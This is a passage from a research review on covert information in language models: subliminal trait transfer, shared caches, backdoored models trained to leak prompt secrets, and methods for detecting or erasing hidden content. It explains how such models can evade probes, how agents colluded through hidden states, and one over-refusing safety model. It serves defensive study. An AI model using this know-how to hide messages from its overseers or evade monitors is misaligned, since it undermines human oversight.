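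The student does not need to match the teacher throughout the network. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers. It still learned to recognise digits if there were enough spare outputs, and so did a student with a different architecture. New random weights in the digit outputs reduced accuracy to chance, and new weights in the spare outputs severely disrupted learning. The student and teacher therefore need to match in the output layer. This condition is looser than a full match, but unrelated models would not normally meet it. Brockers and colleagues expect the layer that scores vocabulary to play the same role in language models, but leave testing this to later work.

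### From the teacher's activations to the student's

In a language model, the trace seems to begin as information in the teacher's activations that the task doesn't need. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared the residual stream under a prompt such as "You love cats" with that under a neutral prompt. The average difference is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

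When the researchers removed the "cat" direction from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, the teacher's numbers transferred almost none of the preference. When they added the direction without the prompt, the numbers did transfer the preference. Continuing a list of numbers does not require this direction. Unlike the studies of secret words in stories, these interventions therefore show that content unrelated to the task shaped the text and, through the text, another model.

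Training gave the student a closely aligned direction of its own. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference. The preference probably transfers because shifting Qwen's activations towards "cat" also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. A student that makes the same shift predicts the teacher's numbers better, and its answers about animals change as a side effect. Consistent with this, preferences did not transfer for animals whose direction could not change the original model's answers, such as giraffes and frogs.

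The preference can also appear in images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student as the text encoder of an image generator, and the generator produced the student's preferred animal more often.

Researchers disagreed for some months about how robust the effect is. Most experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can change. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they called it an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When each rank had a suitable rate, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training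 on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a cat prompt, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

A dataset that looks harmless under one training method can therefore pass on a trait under another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's prompt even from datasets that had hardly changed the students trained on them.

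### Between different models

Later work found transfer without a shared start, though it was usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains below are in percentage points and cover only successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain | Largest gain |
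|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

When the models had different initial weights and data order, 5,010 runs succeeded. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 586, so it does not explain these weak results. But the median gain was only 0.8 points, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The advantage of a shared start was smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different initial weights and training text.

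Transfer between different base models failed more clearly when the trait was a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on text the model generated. Students from the same base reached up to 59.8% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a control. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control, although direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%.

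Transfer between models is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, as it does in some common training methods. Tang and colleagues used this approach to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of that signal was not well hidden, since the teacher's probability for "bear" was itself raised. In a variant that used only the teacher's top tokens, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one after the researchers excluded animal names. But excluding the obvious tokens does not always prevent transfer. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in Hindi and blocked Hindi tokens from its probabilities. A 3-billion-parameter student still answered 44% of new English prompts in Hindi, or 83% when the researchers chose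 the training prompts for their effect.

Ordinary text can also carry a hidden preference between different models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained students on a biased teacher's answers to everyday requests, after filtering out references to the teacher's preference. The method worked whichever models they used, and even after another model had paraphrased every answer. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. Shah and colleagues found that they could predict transfer from how far a sample's activations pointed towards the preference, but only for ordinary text and not for numbers. The traces that are hardest for people to read therefore seem to transfer least well between models.

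Transfer depends on the two models having the same starting weights, which helps protect a model trained on number lists from an unrelated one. This protection is much weaker inside a company, where developers often train a new version from the same base weights on an older version's outputs. Most of the evidence is about simple preferences, which may pass more easily than complicated goals.

### Influence from reading alone

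A model that only reads a text cannot adjust its weights to faint statistical patterns in it. Shah and colleagues tested whether text could still covertly influence such a model. In one experiment, Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 neutral system prompts, and another model separately wrote 100 scenarios with two options each. A judge checked every prompt against every scenario three times, and the researchers dropped any prompt the judge flagged as favouring an option. The most effective of the remaining prompts raised the share of choices for the option Gemma had disfavoured from 3% to 58%.

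The effect is large, but it mainly shows how easily innocuous wording can sway a model. It is not good evidence of a hidden trace, because the prompts' author had no preference to pass on and had not seen the scenarios, and the researchers found the influential prompts by searching among them afterwards.

Shah and colleagues' other reading experiment did start with a trait to pass on. A model instructed to favour risk, for example in sport or finance, wrote harmless-looking questions and answers, and a monitor that had been told the aim screened them. The researchers then put 10 or 20 of the approved examples before a question to one of three Gemini 3 models. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to the examples' subject, the receiving models gave misaligned answers 4.6% to 11.8% of the time in nearly all combinations of model and subject. Neutral examples produced almost none, as did a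 prompt with no examples, so the effect did not come merely from having examples in the prompt.

One approved answer compared a wildflower to a spark in a dry field. In hindsight, a person can see the taste for danger in it, much as a reader can guess a secret word from a story. Shah and colleagues conclude that influence through reading works mostly through meaning, conveyed by framing, emphasis and word choice, even when the text passes a strict filter. They regard their results as an upper limit on what a model could do deliberately, because current models do not appear able to identify their own most influential texts without help.

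### Handing over the cache

Text limits what one model can pass to another, so some developers now have models pass their internal state directly. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining one agent's key–value cache to the cache of a second agent's system prompt, layer by layer. The second agent then continues writing as if it had processed the first agent's text itself. This direct method requires both agents to have the same weights and position encoding. According to *KVMARK* (2026), the handoff preserves all the information in the sender's hidden states and improves accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and coding tests.

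The handoff also passes on content the task does not need. Later positions in the cache can retain traces of the sender's private instructions, so leaving out the instructions themselves does not guarantee that the receiver gets no information about them. *LCGuard* (2026) treats this as a privacy problem and transforms caches before agents share them, which consistently reduced how much sensitive input an adversary could reconstruct. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that inspecting the visible text is not enough to make these handoffs safe.

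Task-irrelevant information in a shared cache could also change what the receiving model does. When two agents have the same weights, the receiver reading the sender's cache performs the same computation as one model reading its own earlier positions. The concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted in a model's cache would therefore have affected a second copy's answers in the same way. But an ordinary sender's incidental preferences may leave traces too weak to affect the receiver.

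Models with different weights can now share caches too. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) trains a translator that converts one model's cache into the form another model would have computed. When the receiver could not see the source text, translated caches beat written messages in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models. The translator is trained to reproduce the receiver's whole cache, so its training does little to filter out information the task does not need.

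## Can hidden content be detected?

Researchers usually look for hidden messages by comparing a suspicious signal with signals that contain no hidden message. Nobody has a reliable supply of such signals for language models, so newer methods measure what a signal enables its readers to do, or search a model's activations for a particular secret.

### Comparing with innocent examples

Under the classical definition of steganography, an inspector can detect a hidden channel to the extent that its messages differ statistically from ordinary ones. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) attributes this definition to Cachin. To measure the difference, the inspector needs many ordinary messages for comparison. For digital photographs, that might mean taking more pictures with the same camera.

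Anwar and colleagues argue that this approach is circular when applied to a model's written reasoning. To collect innocent reasoning, an inspector would already have to know which reasoning is innocent. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning differs between models and training methods. The same problem arises with activations, which people cannot check by reading.

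Looking for unusual text does not reliably detect hidden content either. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether they were a code or a harmless effect of training. Some hiding schemes also reproduce the distribution of ordinary text exactly, so no statistical comparison can detect them.

All fine-tuning changes a model's word probabilities, so a difference in these probabilities between a fine-tuned model and the original proves little about hidden content. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* considers a bank that runs an open model on its own servers, not knowing that an attacker has trained it to leak secrets from its prompts. The attacker's code splits the vocabulary into two groups, and each token the model writes stands for 0 or 1 depending on its group. In the study's tests, which hid one bit per token, the shift in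 probabilities mostly stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

The study also includes a calculation in which a model hides ten bits per token while shifting its probabilities by only 0.038 bits per token. That shift seems far too small. Ten bits require 1,024 groups of tokens, and the calculation assumes the best token in the required group always has a probability of 0.3, but only one group can contain that token. If the other groups share the remaining 20% of the probability evenly, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits, nearly fifty times as much. The argument against relying on statistical shifts is therefore much stronger for small leaks than for large ones.

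Anomaly detection needs only a set of examples in which the model's behaviour is known to be good. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned from easy questions with the first set of names what normal activations look like, then gave anomaly scores to harder questions with names from either set.

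Each detector's score was how often it rated a random abnormal example as stranger than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best average was 0.94 for Mistral 7B but 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, and many of Llama's results outside arithmetic were close to chance. Using a wider variety of names usually made detection harder, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to the names. Activations differ for many harmless reasons, and an anomaly score does not identify which difference matters.

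The trusted examples may not have to be perfectly clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its detector got worse only gradually when up to 5% of those examples contained the behaviour it was meant to find.

### Measuring what a reader can use

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for innocent examples by asking how much a signal helps different readers. They build on a definition by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Suppose a reader already knows X, wants to predict Y and may also see a signal Z. Let V be the class of decoders available to the reader, such as all linear probes. Each decoder assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y and incurs a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest average penalty that any decoder in the class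 can achieve is

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The usable information in the signal is the amount by which seeing it lowers that penalty:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

For example, let Y be the result of a fair coin toss. Without a signal, a decoder can do no better than give each side a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. Suppose that with the signal, the best decoder in a given class gives one side 90% and is right nine times out of ten. Its average penalty is then 0.47 bits, so the signal contains 0.53 bits of usable information for that class. If no decoder in a class can read the signal, the penalty stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero.

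If V contains every possible decoder, this definition gives ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information. For example, decrypting a message makes its content usable, and a network layer can make information readable by a linear probe that could not read it before.

### Comparing an insider with an outsider

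A hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. Anwar and colleagues call the informed reader the receiver and the outsider, a trusted model of similar ability, the sentinel. Penalties based on probabilities are hard to compare between models, so they replace them with a measure of success such as accuracy. They define the steganographic gap as

gap = (receiver's gain from the signal) − (sentinel's gain from the signal)

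The normalised gap is the difference between the receiver's gain and the sentinel's, divided by the receiver's gain. If reading a piece of reasoning raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gains are 30 and 10 percentage points. The gap is then 20 points and the normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67, which means that two-thirds of the benefit was available only to the receiver.

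In the experiments, the model that wrote the reasoning was also the receiver. Both it and the sentinel had to answer questions immediately, with and without the reasoning. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B read its own reasoning in plain English, while the sentinel, a second copy of the model, read a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. As the share of enciphered words increased, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, but the researchers had created the difference between the two texts themselves.

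A more realistic experiment trained models to track coin flips using codewords. One model learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points but raised the accuracy of a model trained without codewords by only about 4, a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that could decode "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

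Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a backdoor that a secret input would activate. Both readers then had to find the secret input in the reasoning. The gap between them grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was larger with sentinels based on GPT-5 than with those based on GPT-4.1, so a newer model is not always a better sentinel. This may be because related models can partly read each other's ciphers or because GPT-5 has stricter guardrails.

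The measure can also correctly show no gap when a model passes on information it should not. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy. The sentinel could read the tone as easily as the trained model could, so there was no private code. But nationality still influenced the decisions through the summaries, so a text can be harmful even if it contains no private code.

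### Limits of the steganographic gap

The result depends on the question the overseer asks. The gap was near zero for maths problems, because rot13 does not change digits and a sentinel could still use the enciphered reasoning to answer them. For the same kind of reasoning, the gap was large when the overseer asked whether the model had mentioned being tested. An overseer must guess what might be hidden and know the right answers to the test questions.

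The measured gap will be too large if a prompt fails to bring out the sentinel's full ability, and too small if it fails to bring out the receiver's or the receiver deliberately performs badly. The test also misses information that the receiver will use only later. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is less likely to reflect a difference in ability. Giving a sentinel more time to reason about the codewords reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out what they meant.

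Anthropic has used a method that works without first choosing a question about the hidden content. It trains one copy of a base model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a paraphrase of that reasoning. If the original reasoning produces a better model, its exact wording may have carried a code. However, Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can lose legitimate steps or preserve the code, and that the base model may not learn to use the code.

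All these experiments concern written reasoning. The gap could in principle be measured for an activation or a key–value cache, but a suitable sentinel would be hard to find. An unrelated model can read another model's text, but it would gain almost nothing from the other model's activations because the two models represent information differently. The gap would therefore be large even if nothing was hidden. A copy of the model from before the suspect training would be a better sentinel, if the training had not greatly changed how the model represents ordinary information.

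### Blocking the channel

When one model passes hidden states to another, an overseer can block the transfer and see what changes. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated auctions where some bidders tried to keep prices low. Their monitor checked whether a hidden state was unusual compared with neutral ones. It also checked whether the receiver bid lower than in a matching run, preferably one with the transfer blocked. Finally, it looked for unusual features in the hidden state.

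On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, unusualness alone scored 0.76 on average when both bidders used the same type of model, while the full monitor scored 0.993. These scores also include cases where the bidders colluded in public text. In a separate test where they colluded only through hidden states, unusualness scored between 0.50 and 0.67, and the comparison of bids scored 1.00. Detection evidently depended on the matching run.

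The researchers planted the message, a fixed code designed to encourage low bids, and told the receiver to infer the sender's intent from it. The monitor requires a matching run for every decision it checks, and someone has to specify which change in behaviour would be harmful. The monitor could miss a message that had no immediate effect on the bids.

### Probing a model trained to leak

The bank with the leaking model could put secrets of its own into prompts and check how easily a probe can read them from the activations. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B with 1,000 four-letter secrets, using 800 to train the probes and the other 200 to test them. Probes on later layers read the secret up to 33% more accurately in models trained to leak it than in the original models.

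We would expect a difference in the later layers, because the leaking model has to choose a token from the group that represents the next bit. The secret was in the prompt, so the original models' activations also revealed something about it, and the defender therefore has to compare the suspect model with a clean one.

The study used two kinds of probe, which require different knowledge:

- One predicts each bit of the coded message, so the defender has to know the attacker's code.
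- The other predicts the vectors that the model uses for the secret's letters, so it works without the code. The defender still needs the model's hidden states, a clean base model and a set of known secrets.

The defender also has to guess what kind of secret the model leaks and how it recognises one. The researchers tested with unfamiliar instructions but kept the secrets in the format used in the attacker's training, for example after the label "secret:". A bank that tested a model only with account numbers might miss that it was trained to leak passwords.

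The difference between leaking and original models persisted when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions. For one version of Llama, the similarity between the probe's prediction and the correct vector was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the original model. The researchers also trained models to write a scrambled version of the secret that nobody could recover from the text. Probes that predicted letter vectors still found a difference in most cases, but probes that predicted bits found one in only three of eight. Detection was least reliable for Ministral when training had changed all its weights. In one such case, the secret was slightly harder to read than in the original model.

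### Secrets that exist only in combination

A follow-up study, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), extended the attack to any four printable characters, which gives about 81 million possible secrets. It used five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and added a small neural network as a second type of probe. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a model only if the secret was unusually readable at every layer they checked. The linear probe missed one of the five leaking models and the neural network missed a different one, so together they caught all five.

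Counting only the secrets recovered in full can greatly underestimate a leak. One model transmitted 96.8% of bits correctly, but got all 32 bits right in only 37.5% of its replies. An attacker could still learn a lot from the other replies. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) warns that useful information may get through even when the complete message is not recovered.

Further training can make these models pass both kinds of probe while continuing to leak. Westphal and colleagues prove a theorem about where the secret must be in a model that does this. The idea is easiest to see with two random bits and a secret that is 1 when they differ:

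| Bit A | Bit N | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, knowing only A or only N leaves the secret at 50–50, but knowing both reveals it. A linear probe on either bit alone therefore cannot predict the secret better than chance. Each bit has zero mutual information with the secret, while the pair has 1 bit. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy.

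For the theorem, Westphal and colleagues divide a model's representation into two parts. N varies only with incidental features of the prompt, such as its phrasing. A is everything else, including the meaning of the text the model is about to write. Let S be the secret and C the visible content of the reply. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The secret is independent of N.
- Someone who sees the output can recover the secret, with at most δ bits of uncertainty left.
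- For any given content, A has the same distribution whatever the secret is, and the same distribution as in the clean model.

The last assumption is the study's definition of passing the detector. It follows that

I(S;A,N) − I(S;A) − I(S;N) ≥ H(S|C) − δ

The left side is the synergy, and H(S|C) is the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the content is known. The reasoning is similar to the two-bit example. A reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the content does, and N reveals nothing because it depends only on phrasing. Together, A and N determine the output, which reveals the secret, so the information must be in their combination. Four random printable characters contain about 26 bits, so if the attacker can recover them perfectly and the content reveals nothing about them, all 26 bits must be stored in the combination.

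A detector that uses both parts might still recover the secret, although Westphal and colleagues expect that it would need many more examples. The division into two parts is also an idealisation. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a transformer's activations almost surely retain every difference between prompts, so no part would be completely free of the secret. Westphal and colleagues assume that such traces are too faint to detect.

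### Making the secret visible again

The theorem also suggests a way to detect these models. In the two-bit example, if N is always 0, A is identical to the secret and a probe can read it. More generally, k bits of variation in N can hide at most k bits of the secret. Assuming perfect recovery, if the secret has 26 bits and the phrasing allows 10 bits of variation in N, at least 16 bits of the secret must be readable from A.

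To reduce variation in phrasing, Westphal and colleagues replaced their test prompts with ones that followed a template, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" As the share of template prompts increased, the secret became easier to read in the activations. Both kinds of probe could again distinguish all five leaking models from their clean versions. The models still transmitted 52% to 77% of secrets in full.

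This test needed clean models for comparison because probes could read a lot about the secret even in a clean model when the whole prompt stayed the same and only the secret changed. Without that comparison, someone could wrongly conclude that a clean model was hiding the secret. Simpler prompts also make the secret easier for a probe to read because they remove unrelated variation. The result fits the theorem, but it does not prove that the models had been hiding the secret in the way the theorem describes.

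### What each method needs

In nearly all these tests, researchers planted the hidden content or trained models to produce it, so they knew what to look for. The detection rates do not measure how often the same methods would find content that a model had started hiding on its own. The rates also depend on resources that an overseer may not have.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
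| Statistical comparison | Many signals known to be innocent | Codes that match ordinary text, or shifts no larger than those from normal fine-tuning |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly trustworthy examples of normal behaviour | Hidden content that is common in the trusted examples or barely changes the activations |
| Steganographic gap | Questions with known answers, a replayable signal and a trusted outsider of similar ability | Content unrelated to the questions, delayed effects and codes the outsider can also read |
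| Blocking the channel | Access to the hidden states, a matching run and a definition of harm | Messages that do not change the behaviour being measured |
| Probes for a secret | Known secrets, hidden states and a clean comparison model | Other kinds of secret, or secrets stored in combination with other variation |
| Probes with template prompts | The same, plus a template that triggers the leak | Leaks that the template does not trigger |

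An overseer could combine these methods. Anwar and colleagues suggest using statistical tests that take little compute to decide which cases to examine more closely with the steganographic gap. Guessing what is hidden is harder to avoid, since both the gap and the probes depend on it, but the overseer could look for candidates in the J-lens's word lists.

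## Can task-irrelevant information be removed?

Most ways of detecting hidden content depend on a guess about what it is. Developers would not have to guess if they could remove all task-irrelevant information from a model's activations. The information bottleneck describes a network that keeps only the information its task needs, and there is a practical way to train one.

### Charging a network for every bit

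Tishby's original objective uses mutual information, which is usually too hard to compute for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a loss that ordinary training can minimise:

loss = average of −log q(y|z) + β·KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

For each input x, the network computes the centre and width of a bell curve, p(z|x), and samples the representation z from it. A second network, q, then predicts the answer y from z alone. The first term penalizes giving the right answer a low probability. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p(z|x) is from r(z), a reference curve that is the same for every input. If every input produced the reference curve, z would reveal nothing about x. The average of this term is at least I(X;Z), so reducing it lowers an upper bound on how much information z carries about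 x.

Suppose z is a single number and the reference curve has centre 0 and width 1. An input whose curve has centre 2 and width 1 receives a penalty of 2.9 bits. Narrowing that curve to a width of 0.1 makes the input easier to distinguish from others, but raises the penalty to 5.5 bits. Training favours the narrower curve only if it improves prediction enough to outweigh the increase in the penalty.

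β sets the penalty per bit, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of Tishby's convention. As β grows, the curves spread out and overlap. At first this mostly blurs together inputs that share an answer, but eventually different answers blur together too, and z carries almost nothing. When Alemi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. By then z held fewer than 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), too few to tell ten digits apart. The best network had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% without a bottleneck. The best results came when the ceiling was between 10 and 100 bits, so even a successful bottleneck may keep several times as much information as the answer needs.

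### Limits on quantity, and ways around them

A discrete bottleneck makes the network choose one of K codes, which can carry at most log₂ K bits. With 16 codes, the limit is 4 bits. If the task is to say whether a picture contains a sphere, the answer takes 1 bit, and the other 3 are enough to encode which of eight colours the sphere is. Reducing K to 2 leaves only 1 bit, but only training determines what that bit represents. The limit also applies to each use separately, and a transformer can use the bottleneck at every position. A secret of four random characters, about 26 bits, would fit through a bottleneck with 1,024 codes in three uses.

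A bottleneck doesn't remove information that can bypass it. If a layer adds a compressed code to the residual stream without replacing what was there, later layers still receive the original. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) proves a general version of this. Adding a correction δ(h) to an activation h leaves its information about the prompt unchanged, as long as different activations still give different sums. This is always true if any two different activations differ by more than their corrections do.

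In split inference, small modules that added corrections to the activations were trained to keep users' prompts from the server. The reader they were trained against could recover only about half of the tokens, but a new reader trained afterwards on the same activations recovered over 85%.

Their own modules replace the activation instead. After each of the first four layers, a module compresses the activation into a few hundred numbers, then expands it again. Training alternates between improving a reader that tries to identify each token and adjusting the modules to make the reader fail without ruining the model's predictions. The table shows how well a newly trained reader identified tokens in Llama 2 7B with modules 256 numbers wide. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

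| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Tokens recovered, with modules | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92% | 63% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical notes | 89% | 54% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal cases | 97% | 54% | 7.8 | 11.9 |

Noorbakhsh and colleagues report about 51% for all three kinds of text when they compare their modules with other defences. Those figures match the results for the reader that took part in training, which did worse than the fresh reader.

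The modules worked mainly because training had penalised what a reader could recover, so a better reader might recover more. Their narrow width does not explain the protection. At 16 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 4,096 bits, and identifying one token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15. Projecting the activations onto the 256 directions in which they vary most, without training against a reader, lowered token recovery by less than three percentage points.

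### Two bottlenecks built for safety

Two recent studies put bottlenecks inside language models to make the models refuse harmful requests more reliably, not to close a hidden channel.

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) added a classifier halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that set a safety bit to 1 for safe prompts and 0 for unsafe ones. This bit and several others formed a discrete code that the upper layers attended to. In training, the same prompt was paired with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0, so the upper layers learned to answer or refuse according to the bit.

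Attempts to elicit harmful answers from the new model succeeded 2% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the original. But the new model answered only about a third of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, while the original answered 95%. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill a Python process". Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 36% to 24%, and on a general knowledge test from 46% to 42%.

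The upper layers receive the lower layers' hidden states as well as the code. When the model is in use, the software picks every bit of the code except the safety bit at random, so those bits contain no information about the prompt. The model still names the capital of France correctly whatever those bits are. The content of the question must therefore reach the upper layers through the hidden states, and a hidden message could do the same.

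Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, tested a defense against an attack that suppresses refusals by adding a direction to a model's activations. After the model's first layer, they inserted a bottleneck, a module that halves the width of the activations and then restores it. Under attack, Llama 2 refused 3% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 55%, and fine-tuning with the bottleneck raised it to 95%. For Qwen2, however, the bottleneck raised refusals only from 11% to 23%. The protected Llama model also refused 30% of harmless requests under attack.

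This module replaces the activation, but 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold as many bits as about 2,200 Llama 2 tokens. The module disrupts one known direction and leaves plenty of room for other information.

### Projecting out a property

Concept erasure removes information about one property instead of limiting the total amount of information. It finds the directions in activation space that predict the property and removes them. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020), trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses and repeats. LEACE (2023) calculates, in one step, the smallest linear edit that prevents linear probes from predicting the property.

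Suppose each activation has two numbers, and four pictures of spheres give these values:

| Sphere | Activation | After erasing the first number |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Red | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Red | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the edit, a linear probe can read the colour from the first number. Afterwards, both colours have the same average activation, (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way can't do better than giving every sphere the same probability of being blue. LEACE guarantees this for the data used to fit it. But a nonlinear probe that squares the second number gets 4 for blue and 1 for red, so it can still identify the colour of every sphere.

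Real representations behave similarly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) applied LEACE to image embeddings and trained new readers to recover the erased attribute. Linear readers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and non-linear readers scored 0.86 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weakening a direction without deleting it gives even less protection, because a newly fitted linear reader can compensate by enlarging its weights (*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, 2026).

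Methods that also target non-linear readers do better. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one network to compress a language model's representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus a label for the erased property. The label supplies the property, so the compressed version doesn't have to contain it, and training penalizes any statistical dependence on it. They tested the method on biographies, erasing gender while trying to preserve profession. With BERT, an older language model, a reader could then identify gender about 56% of the time, close to guessing, and profession about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method preserved 61% accuracy on profession.

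Whether a representation passes such a test still depends on the probe used. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) retrains its non-linear probe repeatedly during erasure, because removing the signal that is easiest to detect can leave others that a new probe finds.

A property may affect the model even if no probe can read it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that an erased image cue can still influence a classifier's decision, because its effects may be non-linear, spread across other units or already part of later calculations. In a language model, later positions can also read the property from the keys and values of any unedited position.

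### Answers that survive unlearning

Erasure edits activations, whereas unlearning retrains a model to forget certain facts. Those facts come from training data rather than the prompt, but the same difficulty arises. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model can stop giving an answer while its hidden states still reveal it.

Researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer to produce the supposedly forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states, then tested the decoders on questions left out of their training. One question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. After unlearning with a common method, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the decoder for layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Several other unlearning methods showed the same pattern on three benchmarks.

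The decoders were trained on questions from the same material as the test questions, so they might have learned some of the facts themselves. Running the same decoders on a model that had never seen the material would have shown how much this affected the results.

A theorem in the study explains how output and hidden state can come apart. Suppose that moving the final hidden vector in some direction raises every logit by the same amount. The softmax cancels the change, so the vector can store a fact along that direction without affecting any token's probability. More generally, the information about the fact that the next token reveals is at most

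ε² · Var(μ)

where ε measures how unevenly the direction shifts the logits, and Var(μ) how much the vector's average position along that direction varies with the fact. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing, however much the hidden vector contains. Training that judges only the output can therefore succeed by making the last step ignore the fact.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a fix called PARS, which also penalises a model for whatever decoders at four of its layers can recover. On a benchmark of news articles, PARS cut the score for reproducing the articles from 56.3 to 0.9. After 75 steps of training on a small part of the removed material, the score rose to 26.8, compared with 39.5 to 78.9 for models unlearned by other methods. PARS therefore removes more than the other methods do, but brief retraining still restores much of the text.

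On a benchmark about fictitious authors, PARS reduced the leakage score from 26.7 to 13.0. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per question, the score fell from 84.3 to 73.7. The study's introduction nonetheless describes PARS's forgetting on this benchmark as "perfect". PARS added about two hours to training runs that had taken one or two, and needed 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

### Leaving the activations alone

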